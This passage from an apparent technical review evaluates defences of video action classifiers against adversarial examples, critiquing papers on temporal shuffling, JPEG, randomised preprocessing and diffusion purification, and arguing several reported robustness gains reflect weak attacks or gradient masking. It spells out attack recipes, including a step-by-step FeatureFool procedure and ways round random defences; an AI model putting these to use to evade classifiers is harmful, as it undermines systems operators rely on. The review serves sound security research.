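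The preprint also contained a clear sign that its EOT attack was too weak. The table gives accuracy in per cent under this attack and under I-FGSM.

| Defence and attack | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN | X3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, I-FGSM | 0.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| No defence, EOT | 5.5 | 7.9 | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| Shuffling, I-FGSM | 94.1 | 89.1 | 70.3 | 37.6 |
| Shuffling, EOT | 97.6 | 94.8 | 74.3 | 52.2 |

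Without a defence, every draw gives the same gradient, so EOT should match I-FGSM exactly if the settings are the same. But EOT left I3D at 5.5%, compared with 0.3% for I-FGSM, and was also weaker on the other three classifiers. The two attacks must have differed in some other way, perhaps in step size or number of steps.

The results with shuffling were just as suspicious, because the EOT attack did worse than I-FGSM on all four classifiers. An attacker who knows about a defence can always ignore that knowledge and run I-FGSM, so a well-built adaptive attack should do at least as well. On I3D, the EOT attack lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points from 97.7% on clean videos.

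In the revised version, I-FGSM with EOT reduced accuracy to 6.2% or less on every classifier. Shuffling defended better when Hwang and colleagues combined EOT with the other two video attacks. I3D kept 59.2% accuracy under the flickering attack and 96.9% under the one-frame attack.

Both attacks limit what the attacker can change. With flickering, the attacker can adjust only three numbers per frame, one for each colour, or 96 for a 32-frame clip. Even so, EOT made flickering much more effective than the version that ignored shuffling, which had left I3D at 82.8%.

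An attacker who perturbs only one frame still has trouble reaching position 31, where I3D is most vulnerable. Three frames are equally likely to fill that position, so the perturbed frame lands there in at most a third of the shuffles. When the system combines ten shuffles, those in which the frame lands elsewhere will probably outweigh the rest.

But an operator cannot choose which attack to face. Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and counting an input as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under every one. By that measure, I3D's robust accuracy with shuffling is at most 0.6% against an attacker with full access. The revised paper still concludes that shuffling performs well under various attacks.

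### Tolerance removes the protection

A defender may retrain a classifier on transformed inputs, or combine its answers over several draws, to limit the damage to clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues argue that this also removes the protection. If F(x) is the label the classifier returns, they call it invariant to a defence when

F(T(x)) = F(x) for every input x and every draw of T.

Such a classifier gives the same answers with the defence as without it, including the wrong answers on attacked inputs.

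They illustrate the argument with inputs that are single numbers. One class follows a normal distribution centred on +1 and the other a normal distribution centred on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier checks only whether the number is positive. The attacker can move each input by up to ε towards the wrong side, and the defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give these percentages:

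| System | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| Random shift, same classifier | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| Random shift, retrained classifier | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| Retrained classifier, vote over many draws | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack. The random shift raises it from 82.2% to 85.7%, but makes the classifier less accurate on clean inputs. Retraining the classifier to allow for the average shift recovers some accuracy but loses some robustness. Voting cancels the remaining randomness, which returns both accuracy and robustness to their original levels. Gao and colleagues prove that in this setting the shift always protects less as the classifier becomes more invariant to it. In their experiments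 on images, robustness also fell after they fine-tuned a model on the defence's output.

The final column shows that the defence lowers accuracy under attack even before retraining, because it causes more mistakes than it prevents. A tester who reports only the surviving share would miss this.

Temporal shuffling is not an exception, even though it protected I3D from unaware attackers with little loss of clean accuracy. I3D is robust to reordering only on ordinary clips. On clips attacked with I-FGSM, shuffling changed nearly all of its predictions, so I3D was not invariant in Gao and colleagues' sense. The adaptive attacker looks for perturbations that survive reordering as well as ordinary content does, and the revised results show that they exist.

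### How defenders can respond

A defender can keep the transformation or its settings secret. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that image quilting may be a stronger defence when the attacker does not know exactly how it works. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a summary of their work, Gao and colleagues accept that randomness makes attacks harder when the attacker can only query the model, especially with few queries. Apart from the guarantees that randomised smoothing provides, they found no evidence that random preprocessing works against an attacker with full access. Secrecy should help most against transfer attackers, who learn nothing from the target while building the video. But the number of common transformations is limited, and an attacker can prepare for several at once.

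Randomness also lets an attacker benefit from uploading the same video repeatedly. Suppose a defence stops a particular video 90% of the time, with an independent draw for each upload. If the attacker uploads the video ten times, the chance that it gets through at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A fixed transformation would give the same result every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness where possible and, if a defence still uses it, testing a version without it. The operator can reduce the variation between uploads by combining many draws, but that brings the system closer to the invariance that Gao and colleagues warn about.

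Some defenders use a wider range of random transformations. Shukla, Turaga and Anand (2020), in *GraCIAS*, attribute BaRT's success to its compounded randomness, and randomise several parts of their own defence. GraCIAS blurs an image with a random number of random filters, then rebuilds it from patterns shared by the blurred copies. The classifier needs fine-tuning to recognise images that BaRT has heavily altered, so BaRT faces the trade-off that Gao and colleagues describe.

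More randomness can also reduce clean accuracy by more than it improves accuracy under attack. In Guesmi and Shafique's tests, doubling the number of BaRT transformations from five to ten lowered ResNet-v2's clean accuracy from 50.8% to 38.1%, while accuracy under PGD by an unaware attacker rose by only one point. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes that randomness rarely helps a defence without a principled reason for using it.

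Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is not robust just because adaptive attacks on it take a lot of computation, since an attack that takes ten seconds instead of one still succeeds. On video, the operator may also need more computation than the attacker. A 30-step attack with ten draws per step needs 300 gradient computations for one clip, while the operator has to classify ten shuffles of every uploaded clip. Heavy computation can also prevent researchers from testing a defence properly, which leaves its robustness unknown.

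Guesmi and Shafique try to make the average less useful to an attacker. They argue that random defences fail because the gradients for different draws point in similar directions. Their defence, also called DRIFT, puts four small trained filters in front of an unchanged classifier. They train the filters to produce gradients that point in different directions, measured by the squared cosine of the angle between them, while preserving the classifier's answers on clean images.

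In their tests, filters trained without the disagreement terms kept ResNet-v2's accuracy at 75.7% against an unaware attacker but only 3.7% against an adaptive one. With those terms, the figures were 76.2% and 53.8%. Across the four classifiers, accuracy was 48–57% under EOT alone and 54–64% under EOT with BPDA. The lower range is the better guide because the filters have exact gradients, so BPDA only discards information by replacing the filters with the identity function.

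Even the lower figures may be too high. VMI, an attack not adapted to the transformation, reduced ResNet-v2 to 53.4%, slightly below the 53.8% under adaptive PGD, so the adaptive attack was probably not as strong as it could be. Guesmi and Shafique checked that the gradients matched small measured changes in the loss, which is evidence against gradient masking. A single perturbation can work for every draw even when the gradients disagree. In the two-frame example, changing both pixels by +1 fooled the classifier in either order, even though the squared cosine between the two gradients was only 0.36.

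## What transfer attacks do to defended video classifiers

An attacker who has the target model and knows about the defence can usually get past an input transformation. A transfer attacker has neither advantage, so a defence that needs little compute should have its best chance against them. Few researchers have tested this on video. Jiang and colleagues did, comparing their own learned cleaning method with JPEG compression, wavelet denoising and temporal shuffling on the same benchmark.

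### A direct transfer test

Jiang and colleagues took one video from each of UCF-101's 101 classes and one from each of 100 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 classes. Their two classifiers, Non-local and SlowFast, both build on a 50-layer ResNet and take 32 frames as input. In most of the tests, the attacker had access to the target model and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The transfer test used a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of temporal translation with momentum. Jiang and colleagues attacked SlowFast with perturbations built on Non-local, and vice versa, on both datasets, and averaged the four results.

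Without a defence, the classifiers recognised 32.3% of the attacked videos. JPEG compression raised this to 34.5% and temporal shuffling to 33.3%.

The four tests add up to 402 attacked clips, so JPEG's gain is about nine clips and shuffling's is about four. An accuracy near 33% on 402 clips has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 / 402) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because the 402 clips come from only 201 different videos. Both gains are well inside it.

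That calculation is a little too strict a test of the defences. The attack did not take them into account, so each defence presumably received the same attacked clips as the undefended classifiers, and only the clips whose result changed matter. If b clips went from wrong to right and c went from right to wrong, chance could produce a difference of up to about 1.96 × √(b + c). For JPEG, b − c is about nine, which exceeds that range only if fewer than about 21 clips changed, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how many did.

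Shuffling's net gain, b − c, is about four clips. Even if only four clips changed, all for the better, that would happen by chance one time in 16. Shuffling almost certainly changed more than four, since it made the classifiers wrong on about 24 of the 402 unattacked clips, and the more clips change, the more easily chance produces a net gain of four. Its gain therefore cannot be distinguished from chance. JPEG's gain might be real, but it would still leave about two thirds of the attacked clips misclassified.

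### Why shuffling stops PGD but not temporal translation

The benchmark's other tests help explain this failure. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy, in per cent, across the four combinations of classifier and dataset. The attacker had access to the target model in every test, but knew about the defence only in the tests shown in the last three columns.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | Temporal translation | PGD + BPDA | Temporal translation + BPDA | EOT + BPDA |
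|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 4.0–8.9 | 5.0–11.8 | – | – | – |
| JPEG | 97–99 | 3.0–8.9 | 5.9–13.9 | 3.0–9.9 | 7.0–16.8 | 3.0–11.9 |
| Wavelet denoising | 98–100 | 3.0–8.9 | 5.0–12.9 | 3.0–9.9 | 5.0–12.9 | 3.0–9.9 |
| Temporal shuffling | 92–96 | 74.2–86.0 | 4.0–12.9 | 4.0–12.9 | 2.0–9.9 | 3.0–5.9 |

JPEG and wavelet denoising made almost no difference to any attack. Shuffling worked very well against PGD but not at all against temporal translation. With shuffling, Non-local's accuracy on UCF-101 was 84.1% under PGD and 12.9% under temporal translation. The latter is 13 clips, one more than the undefended network classified correctly.

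Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to temporal translation's ability to handle different temporal patterns, and the attack's weights support this. With Wei and colleagues' settings, about 70% of the total weight goes to copies of the clip shifted by one, two or three frames. Temporal shuffling moves each run of frames by the same distances when it uses the settings for I3D, the network on which Non-local is built. Shuffling moves each run separately, so the classifier never receives one of the attacker's shifted copies as a whole. But the perturbation on each frame already has to work in the neighbouring positions, and shuffling moves it to one of them.

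Wei and colleagues chose those shifts to make the attack transfer between models, and their paper does not test any defence. An attacker who wants only better transfer can therefore defeat shuffling without knowing about it. The two attacks were about equally strong against undefended networks, so the attacker loses very little by using the shifts.

The same could happen with defences that move the picture within the frame. Wei and colleagues combined temporal translation with Dong and colleagues' translation-invariant attack, which is designed to withstand small sideways shifts. A one-step version of the combined attack fooled undefended classifiers on 63.2% of Kinetics clips, compared with 54.4% for the translation-invariant attack alone. Nobody has reported how well the combination works against cropping or resizing on video. Wei and colleagues suggest defending against their attack by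 checking whether a video is consistent over time, because their perturbations are inconsistent from frame to frame.

### Attackers who expect the defence

When the attacker knew about shuffling, PGD was as effective as temporal translation. Accuracy under PGD fell from 74–86% to 4–13%, and averaging over 20 draws of the defence lowered it to 3–6%.

Even these figures may overstate how well shuffling works. Jiang and colleagues' BPDA formula replaces the defence with the identity function on the backward pass. For shuffling, this assigns the gradient at each position to the frame that was originally there instead of the frame that the shuffle moved there. An attacker could use the exact gradient instead, without extra computation.

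Jiang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks that sets its own step sizes, on 30 UCF-101 videos. They kept the sample small because one of the attacks could take 10.3 hours on a single video. Accuracy with shuffling was 3.3%, or one video out of 30. That result is consistent with a true accuracy as high as 17%, but not with one close to 84%.

Knowing about JPEG or wavelet denoising gave the attacker nothing. The unaware attacks had already pushed accuracy down to about the undefended level.

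### A test in which compression and resizing helped

Simple defences did better against temporal translation in *ReToMe-VA* (2024), by Gao, Chen and colleagues, some of whom helped design that attack. The researchers built perturbations on Slow-50, SlowFast's slow pathway used as a standalone network, and tested them on eight other classifiers, four convolutional networks and four transformers. They used 400 Kinetics clips, one per class, that every model classified correctly. The table gives the average attack success rate over the eight targets, in per cent.

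| Attack | No defence | Random resizing and padding | JPEG | Bit-depth reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal translation | 41.9 | 29.5 | 31.7 | 38.6 |
| ReToMe-VA | 54.6 | 51.0 | 52.7 | 54.6 |
| ACE (colour filter) | 7.5 | 9.3 | 10.4 | 12.8 |

Resizing cut the temporal translation attack's success rate by 12 percentage points, and JPEG compression cut it by 10. With 400 clips and eight targets, differences this large are not sampling error.

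Most of the defences' average benefit must have come from the four convolutional targets. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 66–97% of clips against them but on only 4–11% against the transformers, which therefore had almost no room to improve. If the transformers' figures stayed the same, JPEG cut average success against the convolutional networks from 77% to about 57%, and resizing cut it to about 52%, so the attack still worked more than half the time.

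It is not clear why JPEG helped so much more here than in the test by Jiang and colleagues. They added momentum to the attack, which makes a perturbation less dependent on the source model and perhaps less fragile. The targets also differed, and the JPEG quality may have too. An operator who reads only one of these two papers would think the question is more settled than it is.

ReToMe-VA, an attack by Gao, Chen and colleagues, lost at most four points against any of the three defences. It converts the frames into the internal representation of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and changes that representation instead of adding a capped perturbation to the pixels. It makes these changes during the last five of 20 denoising steps so that the finished frames fool the source model. A second loss term keeps the layout close to the original. The attack merges matching patches across frames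 so that the same object changes in the same way throughout the clip.

The attack makes slight changes in texture, such as giving a ball of yarn a different surface. JPEG compression and rounding remove fine noise but leave most texture alone, which is probably why they have so little effect on the attack. Merging patches across frames might also help the attack survive shuffling, but Gao, Chen and colleagues did not test that.

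The last row of the table shows how a defence can make an attack look stronger. ACE, which recolours the frames, rarely fools a classifier it was not built on, but its success rate rose from 7.5% to 12.8% with bit-depth reduction. This can happen because every wrong answer counts as a success for the attack, including those that the transformation causes by itself. Bit-depth reduction raised the success rate of six of the eight older attacks that modify colours, textures or content. The other two, ReColorAdv and ACA, have figures that are identical to two decimal places under both JPEG and bit-depth reduction, which looks like a copying mistake.

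The choice of architecture protected the targets much more than any of the three transformations did. Perturbations transferred poorly between transformers and convolutional networks in both directions. Those built by temporal translation on VTN, a video transformer, fooled two other transformers on 65% and 84% of clips, but fooled the convolutional Slow and TPN networks on only 6–11%. An operator can't rely on this protection, because an attacker can build the perturbation on several models of different kinds. But when a defended transformer scores well against an attack built on a convolutional network, the score may be due almost entirely to its architecture rather than the defence.

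### Rotation, blur and cropping

Plinskiy and colleagues tested several transformations that the other video papers leave out. Their attacker has the target model and adapts to the defence where possible, so this is not a transfer test, but the results are still a useful guide to which transformations are worth trying. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on 100 Kinetics clips, averaged over the benchmark's classifiers. "Korhonen" is an attack named after its first author.

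| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Korhonen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Temporal shuffling | 5.3 | 8.8 | 24.9 |
| Temporal median | 3.8 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2 | 9.5 | 34.7 |
| Crop and resize | 9.2 | 16.1 | 56.0 |
| Rotation | 14.0 | 22.5 | 58.0 |

Rotation was the best of the group against all three attacks, but it moderately reduces accuracy on clean videos. Dividing each robust accuracy by the share of attacks that failed gives a clean accuracy of about 69% with rotation and 74% without it. Some operators might reasonably accept losing five points on clean videos to gain 15 against MI-FGSM. However, the gain may not persist against attacks with more steps, because an attacker needs enough steps to average over the draws of a random defence, and these attacks had only 20.

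The temporal median, which smooths over neighbouring frames, lowered accuracy under every attack in the benchmark. By contrast, rotation or cropping stopped the Korhonen attack on about half of all clips, and even blur and shuffling helped against it.

### One pattern in every frame

A perturbation that repeats in every frame stays intact under any reordering. *FeatureFool* tests this with an attack that does no optimisation at all. The attacker proceeds as follows:

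1. Take any video, which need not resemble the one to be disguised, and estimate how far each pixel moves between neighbouring frames.
2. Choose the frame with the most movement.
3. Run the video through a source classifier and compute how strongly each pixel of the chosen frame supports the class score. Guided backpropagation, the method used here, keeps only positive contributions as it works back through the layers, which gives a sharp map of the features that matter.
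4. Multiply this feature map by 0.4, cap it at the perturbation budget, and add it to every frame of the video to be disguised.

The attacker never computes a gradient on the disguised video and never queries the target. The map contains no negative values, so the attack can only brighten pixels. *FeatureFool* gives no number for the perturbation budget, but its picture-quality measurements correspond to a typical change of 8 to 10 levels on the 0–255 scale. This is comparable to changing every pixel by 8/255 or slightly more, although a few pixels may change much more.

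The researchers tested C3D and I3D on 100 clips from each of three datasets, using only clips that the target model had classified correctly beforehand. They tried two video defences, temporal shuffling and defence patterns (learned overlays covered in the next section). The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| Target and dataset | No defence, map from the target itself | No defence, map from the other network | Shuffling | Defence patterns |
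|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 70 | 68 | 66 | 64 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 72 | 65 | 65 | 67 |
| C3D, Kinetics-400 | 70 | 67 | 62 | 64 |
| I3D, UCF-101 | 74 | 66 | 65 | 66 |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 73 | 64 | 64 | 68 |
| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 72 | 65 | 63 | 67 |

The attack succeeded 64–68% of the time when the feature map came from the other network rather than the target network. The headline rates of 70–74% are not transfer results, because they used a feature map from the target network itself.

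How much the defences helped is unclear because *FeatureFool* does not specify which network supplied the maps in the defence test. If the target supplied them, shuffling lowered the attack's success rate by about eight percentage points on average, and defence patterns lowered it by about six. If the other network supplied them, shuffling lowered it by less than two points and defence patterns did not lower it. The success rates with the defences in place are the same in either case, and the attack still succeeds on more than 60% of clips.

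It is also unclear which videos the researchers tested. They fed "100 adversarial videos" into each defence and measured the fraction of "still-successful attacks". These videos were probably the whole test set, including the 26 to 30 clips on which the attack had failed without a defence, because each test set contains exactly 100 clips and the formula for the measure counts every wrong answer, whether or not the attack had worked before. But the wording could also mean that all 100 had fooled the classifier beforehand. In that case the defences stopped about a third of the attacks, and the overall success rate fell from 70–74% to 43–50%, which would be a respectable result for methods that need so little computation.

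Shuffling itself causes some of the wrong answers. *FeatureFool* reports no accuracy for shuffled clean clips, but in tests by Jiang and colleagues, shuffling caused wrong answers on 4–8% of such clips. If it did the same to a similar share of the clips that had resisted the attack, it would add only one or two points to the attack's success rate. Accuracy in ordinary use would fall by more, since most uploads are not attacks. The shuffling settings may also not have suited this test, because Hwang and colleagues tuned them for an I3D that takes 32 frames, and the I3D here took 16 on two of the three datasets.

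Shuffling was more effective against the other attacks in the comparison than against FeatureFool. One of them overlays semi-transparent text comments on the video and chooses their positions by querying the undefended target thousands of times. Without a defence, it succeeded on 70–76% of clips, about as often as FeatureFool, but with shuffling it succeeded on only 46–52%. An attack tuned so closely to the target's outputs may depend more on the exact frame order than an attack that uses a pattern from an unrelated video.

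FeatureFool's success may partly reflect weak targets. I3D scored only 61.7% on UCF-101 and 47.9% on HMDB-51 before any attack, and weak classifiers are probably easier to confuse. The researchers compared the feature map with two other kinds of attention map but not with an ordinary overlay of the same brightness, so part of the effect may come from simply covering the picture. At full strength the attack succeeded 95–97% of the time, but structural similarity to the original video (where 1 is an exact match) fell from about 0.88 to between 0.30 and 0.39.

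### Targets built on a public model

Jiang and colleagues and Gao, Chen and colleagues tested transfer between separate networks. In practice, an operator may train a large public video model further, or keep it unchanged and add a small network on top. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attack such systems using only the public model, without labels, training data or queries.

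The Transferable Video Attack (TVA) changes the features that the public model computes for each frame. One loss term pushes these features away from their original values. A second compares clean and altered features across frames, in both directions, and a third makes neighbouring frames' features less alike. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

Lu and colleagues tested it on systems that find actions in long videos and mark when they start and end. The score, mean average precision, reflects both the labels and the timing. Three of the systems used the public video model VideoMAE unchanged, and their scores fell from about 50% to less than 0.5%. A fourth used a version of VideoMAE that had been trained further, and its score fell from 53.2% to 4.1%. MI-FGSM on the same features, without the extra loss terms, cut the first three scores to about 7% and the fourth to 19.2%.

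Methods that prepare the perturbation for transformed inputs did not help here. The translation-invariant attack was weaker than MI-FGSM on all four systems, and BSR, which rearranges and rotates blocks of the picture, had almost no effect. The attacks had only four steps, so a random method had little chance to average over its draws. There is also less overfitting to correct when the source model is already part of the target, so the extra preparation gains the attacker little.

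When part of such a system comes from a public model, an attacker has the weights for that part even if the operator adds a private transformation. This attacker is much closer to the gray-box attacker in the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues than to a transfer attacker. In that gray-box setting, the temporal translation attack held the JPEG, wavelet denoising and shuffling defences to 14% or less.

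## Learned restoration and diffusion purification

The defences described so far use fixed operations such as compression, noise or shuffling. A defender can instead train the step that cleans the video. The learned defences built for video range from a pattern added to every clip, which needs almost no computation, to diffusion models that take several seconds per clip.

### Defences fitted to one classifier

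*Defending Video Recognition Model Against Adversarial Perturbations via Defense Patterns* (Lee and Ro, 2024) describes the defence in this section that needs the least computation. The defender adds a pattern p to the frames of each incoming video, so the classifier computes f(x + p) instead of f(x). The defender generates p using the trained classifier, without changing its weights. The pattern resembles an adversarial perturbation, but it is chosen to help the classifier.

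Lee and Ro report better robustness on two datasets. Song, Cong and colleagues object that the method requires knowing the attack type in advance (*Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, 2024). The patterns probably did little to stop *FeatureFool*. Adding a pattern p to the input x also does not hide the gradient, so an attacker who has the pattern can attack f(x + p) like any other model.

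OUDefend, by Lo and colleagues, repairs the classifier's internal features instead of the video. Most restoration networks shrink their input and then expand it, which lets each filter cover a large area but loses fine detail. OUDefend has a small branch of this kind and a larger one that expands the features and then shrinks them, which preserves local detail. It merges the outputs of the two branches and adds the result to the original features.

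Lo and colleagues placed the OUDefend block inside a 3D ResNet-18 and trained the whole network on attacked videos. The block adds only 0.6 million parameters to the network's 33 million, but the gain in robustness is small. Under PGD with a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 33.94% with adversarial training alone and 34.18% with OUDefend. The largest gain was against an attack that changes only a border around the frame, where accuracy rose from 74.81% to 81.76%.

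Each score comes from a separate copy of the network, trained on the attack it was tested against. An operator would have to choose one copy without knowing which attack to expect. The reported clean accuracy of 77.9% comes from another copy, trained only on clean videos, so it does not show how much accuracy the adversarially trained copies lose on clean videos.

### Compressing and rebuilding with trained networks

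SecVID, Song and colleagues' own defence, is a separate cleaning step that leaves the classifier unchanged. It borrows from compressive sensing, a technique for reconstructing a signal from few measurements when most of the signal's values are near zero in some representation. SecVID processes each frame as follows:

1. A convolutional network converts the three colour values of each pixel into twelve values, most of them near zero.
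2. The software replaces each group of values with the nearest of 1,024 standard groups, which it found earlier by clustering the training data.
3. A second convolutional network rebuilds the frame from these standard groups.

If each group holds the twelve values for one pixel, the second step leaves 10 bits of information per pixel, compared with 24 in the original. This makes it similar to bit-depth reduction, except that it is learned. On one set of attacked UCF-101 videos, C3D's accuracy was 83.5% with the clustering and 63.3% without it.

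The two networks learn to reproduce clean videos, with extra loss terms that reward smooth motion and values near zero. The networks need the classifier's training videos but not the classifier itself. On a machine with four graphics cards, training took about 7.5 hours for UCF-101 and 15 hours for HMDB-51, and the clustering took about another 8 hours.

Song and colleagues tested SecVID on 3,911 attacked videos that had fooled an undefended C3D or I3D. Across 20 combinations of attack, classifier and dataset, SecVID restored the correct label for 79–100% of the videos, compared with 54–71% for DiffPure, the diffusion defence. SecVID lowered clean accuracy by two to five percentage points and raised the time to classify a video from 6–11 milliseconds to 14–34.

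These results mostly concern attackers who do not know about the defence. The one test aimed at SecVID covered 5% of each frame with a square patch of random noise, and SecVID still classified 72–89% of those videos correctly. Song and colleagues argue that the defence should work similarly against attackers with full access, but they did not test an attack that uses gradients through SecVID. An attacker could compute exact gradients for the two networks and use BPDA for the clustering step, without averaging over random draws, because SecVID is deterministic once trained.

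The attacks may also have been too weak. When Song and colleagues raised the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 64/255, a quarter of the full brightness range, SecVID's score stayed at 100% against one attack and about 92% against another. The results are also inconsistent. With the same settings, I3D scores 83.0% against untargeted StyleFool attacks on HMDB-51 in the main comparison but 100% in two later tests.

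### Adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Its training consists of adding noise to clean pictures and learning to predict that noise. DiffPure, introduced for still images in 2022 by Nie and colleagues, uses this ability for purification. It adds noise to the incoming image,

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · η,

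where η is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a is a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as t, the number of noise steps, rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier receives the result.

For example, if a = 0.9, the image keeps 95% of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, a perturbation of 4/255 on the original scale is about 0.03, so the noise is ten times larger. The model has learned what clean images look like, so it should rebuild the content without the perturbation. More noise hides the perturbation better but destroys more of the content.

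DiffPure is similar to denoised smoothing, but it denoises in many steps and normally classifies a single cleaned copy, without a vote or a mathematical guarantee.

Jiang and colleagues adapted DiffPure to video using ModelScope, a public text-to-video model. They tried two samplers. DDPM, the original sampler, took 101 small steps and added fresh randomness along the way. DDIM skipped most steps, taking only six, and added no randomness during denoising. "DiffPure" below means the DDPM version, which gave better protection.

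Cleaning each frame separately with an image model worked less well. DiffPure with Stable Diffusion lowered the Non-local network's accuracy on clean UCF-101 clips to 49.5%, compared with 94.1% after cleaning with the video model. An image model has no information about neighbouring frames, so it can rebuild the same object differently from one frame to the next.

### How VideoPure works

VideoPure, Jiang and colleagues' own method, uses the same public video model without further training. It replaces DiffPure's random noise with noise calculated from the video, and classifies several partly cleaned versions. The steps are as follows:

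1. **Encode the clip.** ModelScope's encoder compresses each 224 by 224 frame to a 28 by 28 grid with four values per cell. A 32-frame clip shrinks from 4.8 million numbers to about 100,000.
2. **Invert the diffusion.** The method runs the DDIM sampler backwards for six steps to find a noisy version from which the sampler could recover the clip. Ordinary inversion recovers the perturbation too. VideoPure therefore takes the noise that the model predicts for the first frame and uses it for every frame.
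3. **Denoise.** The sampler runs forwards again for six steps. At each step, the method also calculates an estimate of the fully cleaned clip.
4. **Adjust for space and time.** The method changes each estimate to lower a loss with two parts. The spatial part pushes the estimate away from the incoming clip, to remove more of the perturbation. The temporal part uses optical flow to keep neighbouring frames consistent.
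5. **Vote.** The decoder turns the six estimates and the final result back into video. The classifier labels all seven, and the most common label wins.

In symbols, if z_t is the noisy encoded clip at step t and e_t is the noise predicted by the model, the estimate in step 3 is

ẑ = (z_t − √(1 − a) · e_t) / √a.

This is the noise equation solved for the clean clip. The adjusted estimates are used only in the vote. When Jiang and colleagues fed them back into the denoising, clean accuracy fell from 96.0% to 79.2%.

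Copying the first frame's noise to the other frames during inversion accounts for most of the protection against attackers unaware of the defence. For the Non-local model on UCF-101, this raised accuracy under PGD from 36.6% with ordinary inversion to 94.1%.

### Results against transfer attacks

Both diffusion methods did better than the simple transformations in Jiang and colleagues' transfer test. DiffPure raised accuracy on the attacked videos from 32.3% to 48.7%, and VideoPure raised it to 50.8%. The test had about 400 clips, so VideoPure classified about 74 more clips correctly than no defence, far too many to be chance, but only about eight more than DiffPure.

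That still leaves half of the attacked clips misclassified. VideoPure also causes a few mistakes on clean clips, where accuracy was 91–98%.

The extra protection takes a lot of computing time. On one GeForce 3090 graphics card, VideoPure took 8.5 seconds per clip, DiffPure took 37.8 and the faster DDIM version of DiffPure took 3.0. At those speeds, one card could process about 10,000 clips a day with VideoPure, or 2,300 with DiffPure. Song and colleagues measured about 0.45 seconds per video for DiffPure, but they used shorter clips and newer hardware, so the times are not directly comparable.

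Temporal translation, the attack used in the transfer test, is also VideoPure's main weakness when the attacker has access to the target model. With the Non-local model on UCF-101, VideoPure's accuracy was 94.1% against PGD but 55.4% against temporal translation, with neither attack adapted to the defence. Jiang and colleagues suggest that temporal translation distorts the optical flow and so disrupts the adjustment step. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because accuracy in their ablation was 54.5% even without that step. DiffPure's accuracy also fell, from 88.2% to 72.3%, although it doesn't use optical flow.

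### Scores that rise when the attacker learns about the defence

Jiang and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of VideoPure. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the Non-local model on UCF-101 with a perturbation budget of 4/255. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack designed against diffusion defences. It computes the gradient in segments to save memory and adds a loss on the intermediate denoising results.

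| Attack | Knows the defence | DiffPure | VideoPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94 | 96 |
| PGD | No | 88.2 | 94.1 |
| PGD + BPDA | Yes | 72.3 | 100 |
| Temporal translation | No | 72.3 | 55.4 |
| Temporal translation + BPDA | Yes | 62.4 | 80.2 |
| EOT + BPDA | Yes | 39.6 | 97.0 |
| PGD + DiffAttack | Yes | 65.4 | 89.1 |

Knowing about the defence helped the attacker against DiffPure, as expected, but made both PGD and temporal translation less effective against VideoPure. Since an adaptive attacker can always use the attack designed without that knowledge, VideoPure's true robust accuracy cannot be higher than 55.4% and may well be lower.

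VideoPure's lowest scores for the other three combinations of classifier and dataset are 61.0%, 63.4% and 66.0%. Jiang and colleagues instead average over the six attacks, which gives 78.9–85.9% for the four combinations. DiffPure's lowest scores are 39.6–54.0%, so VideoPure still leads by lowest score, but possibly only because the attacks worked better on DiffPure.

The score of 100% is also higher than VideoPure's 96% on clean clips. PGD with BPDA was meant to cause mistakes, but it corrected the few that VideoPure had made. A larger budget did not help the attacker either:

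| Budget | DiffPure, unaware PGD | DiffPure, adaptive PGD | VideoPure, unaware PGD | VideoPure, adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.2 | 72.3 | 94.1 | 100 |
| 8/255 | 82.2 | 40.6 | 85.1 | 100 |
| 16/255 | 67.3 | 32.7 | 73.3 | 100 |

At 16/255, the unaware attack fooled the system on more than a quarter of the clips, so harmful perturbations exist within that budget. The adaptive attack found none of them, which is the pattern that gradient masking produces.

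Jiang and colleagues regard the same results as a success. They set out to make the gradient harder to follow, and say that the vote traps the attack in a local optimum for one of the seven versions. As evidence, they show that the classifier's loss barely rises over 20 attack steps with VideoPure but climbs with the other defences. But a flat loss shows only that this attack made no progress, and the mechanism they describe is gradient masking.

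### Why the adaptive attack probably failed

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that BPDA's identity approximation works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression but badly for diffusion purifiers, which make larger structured changes even to clean images.

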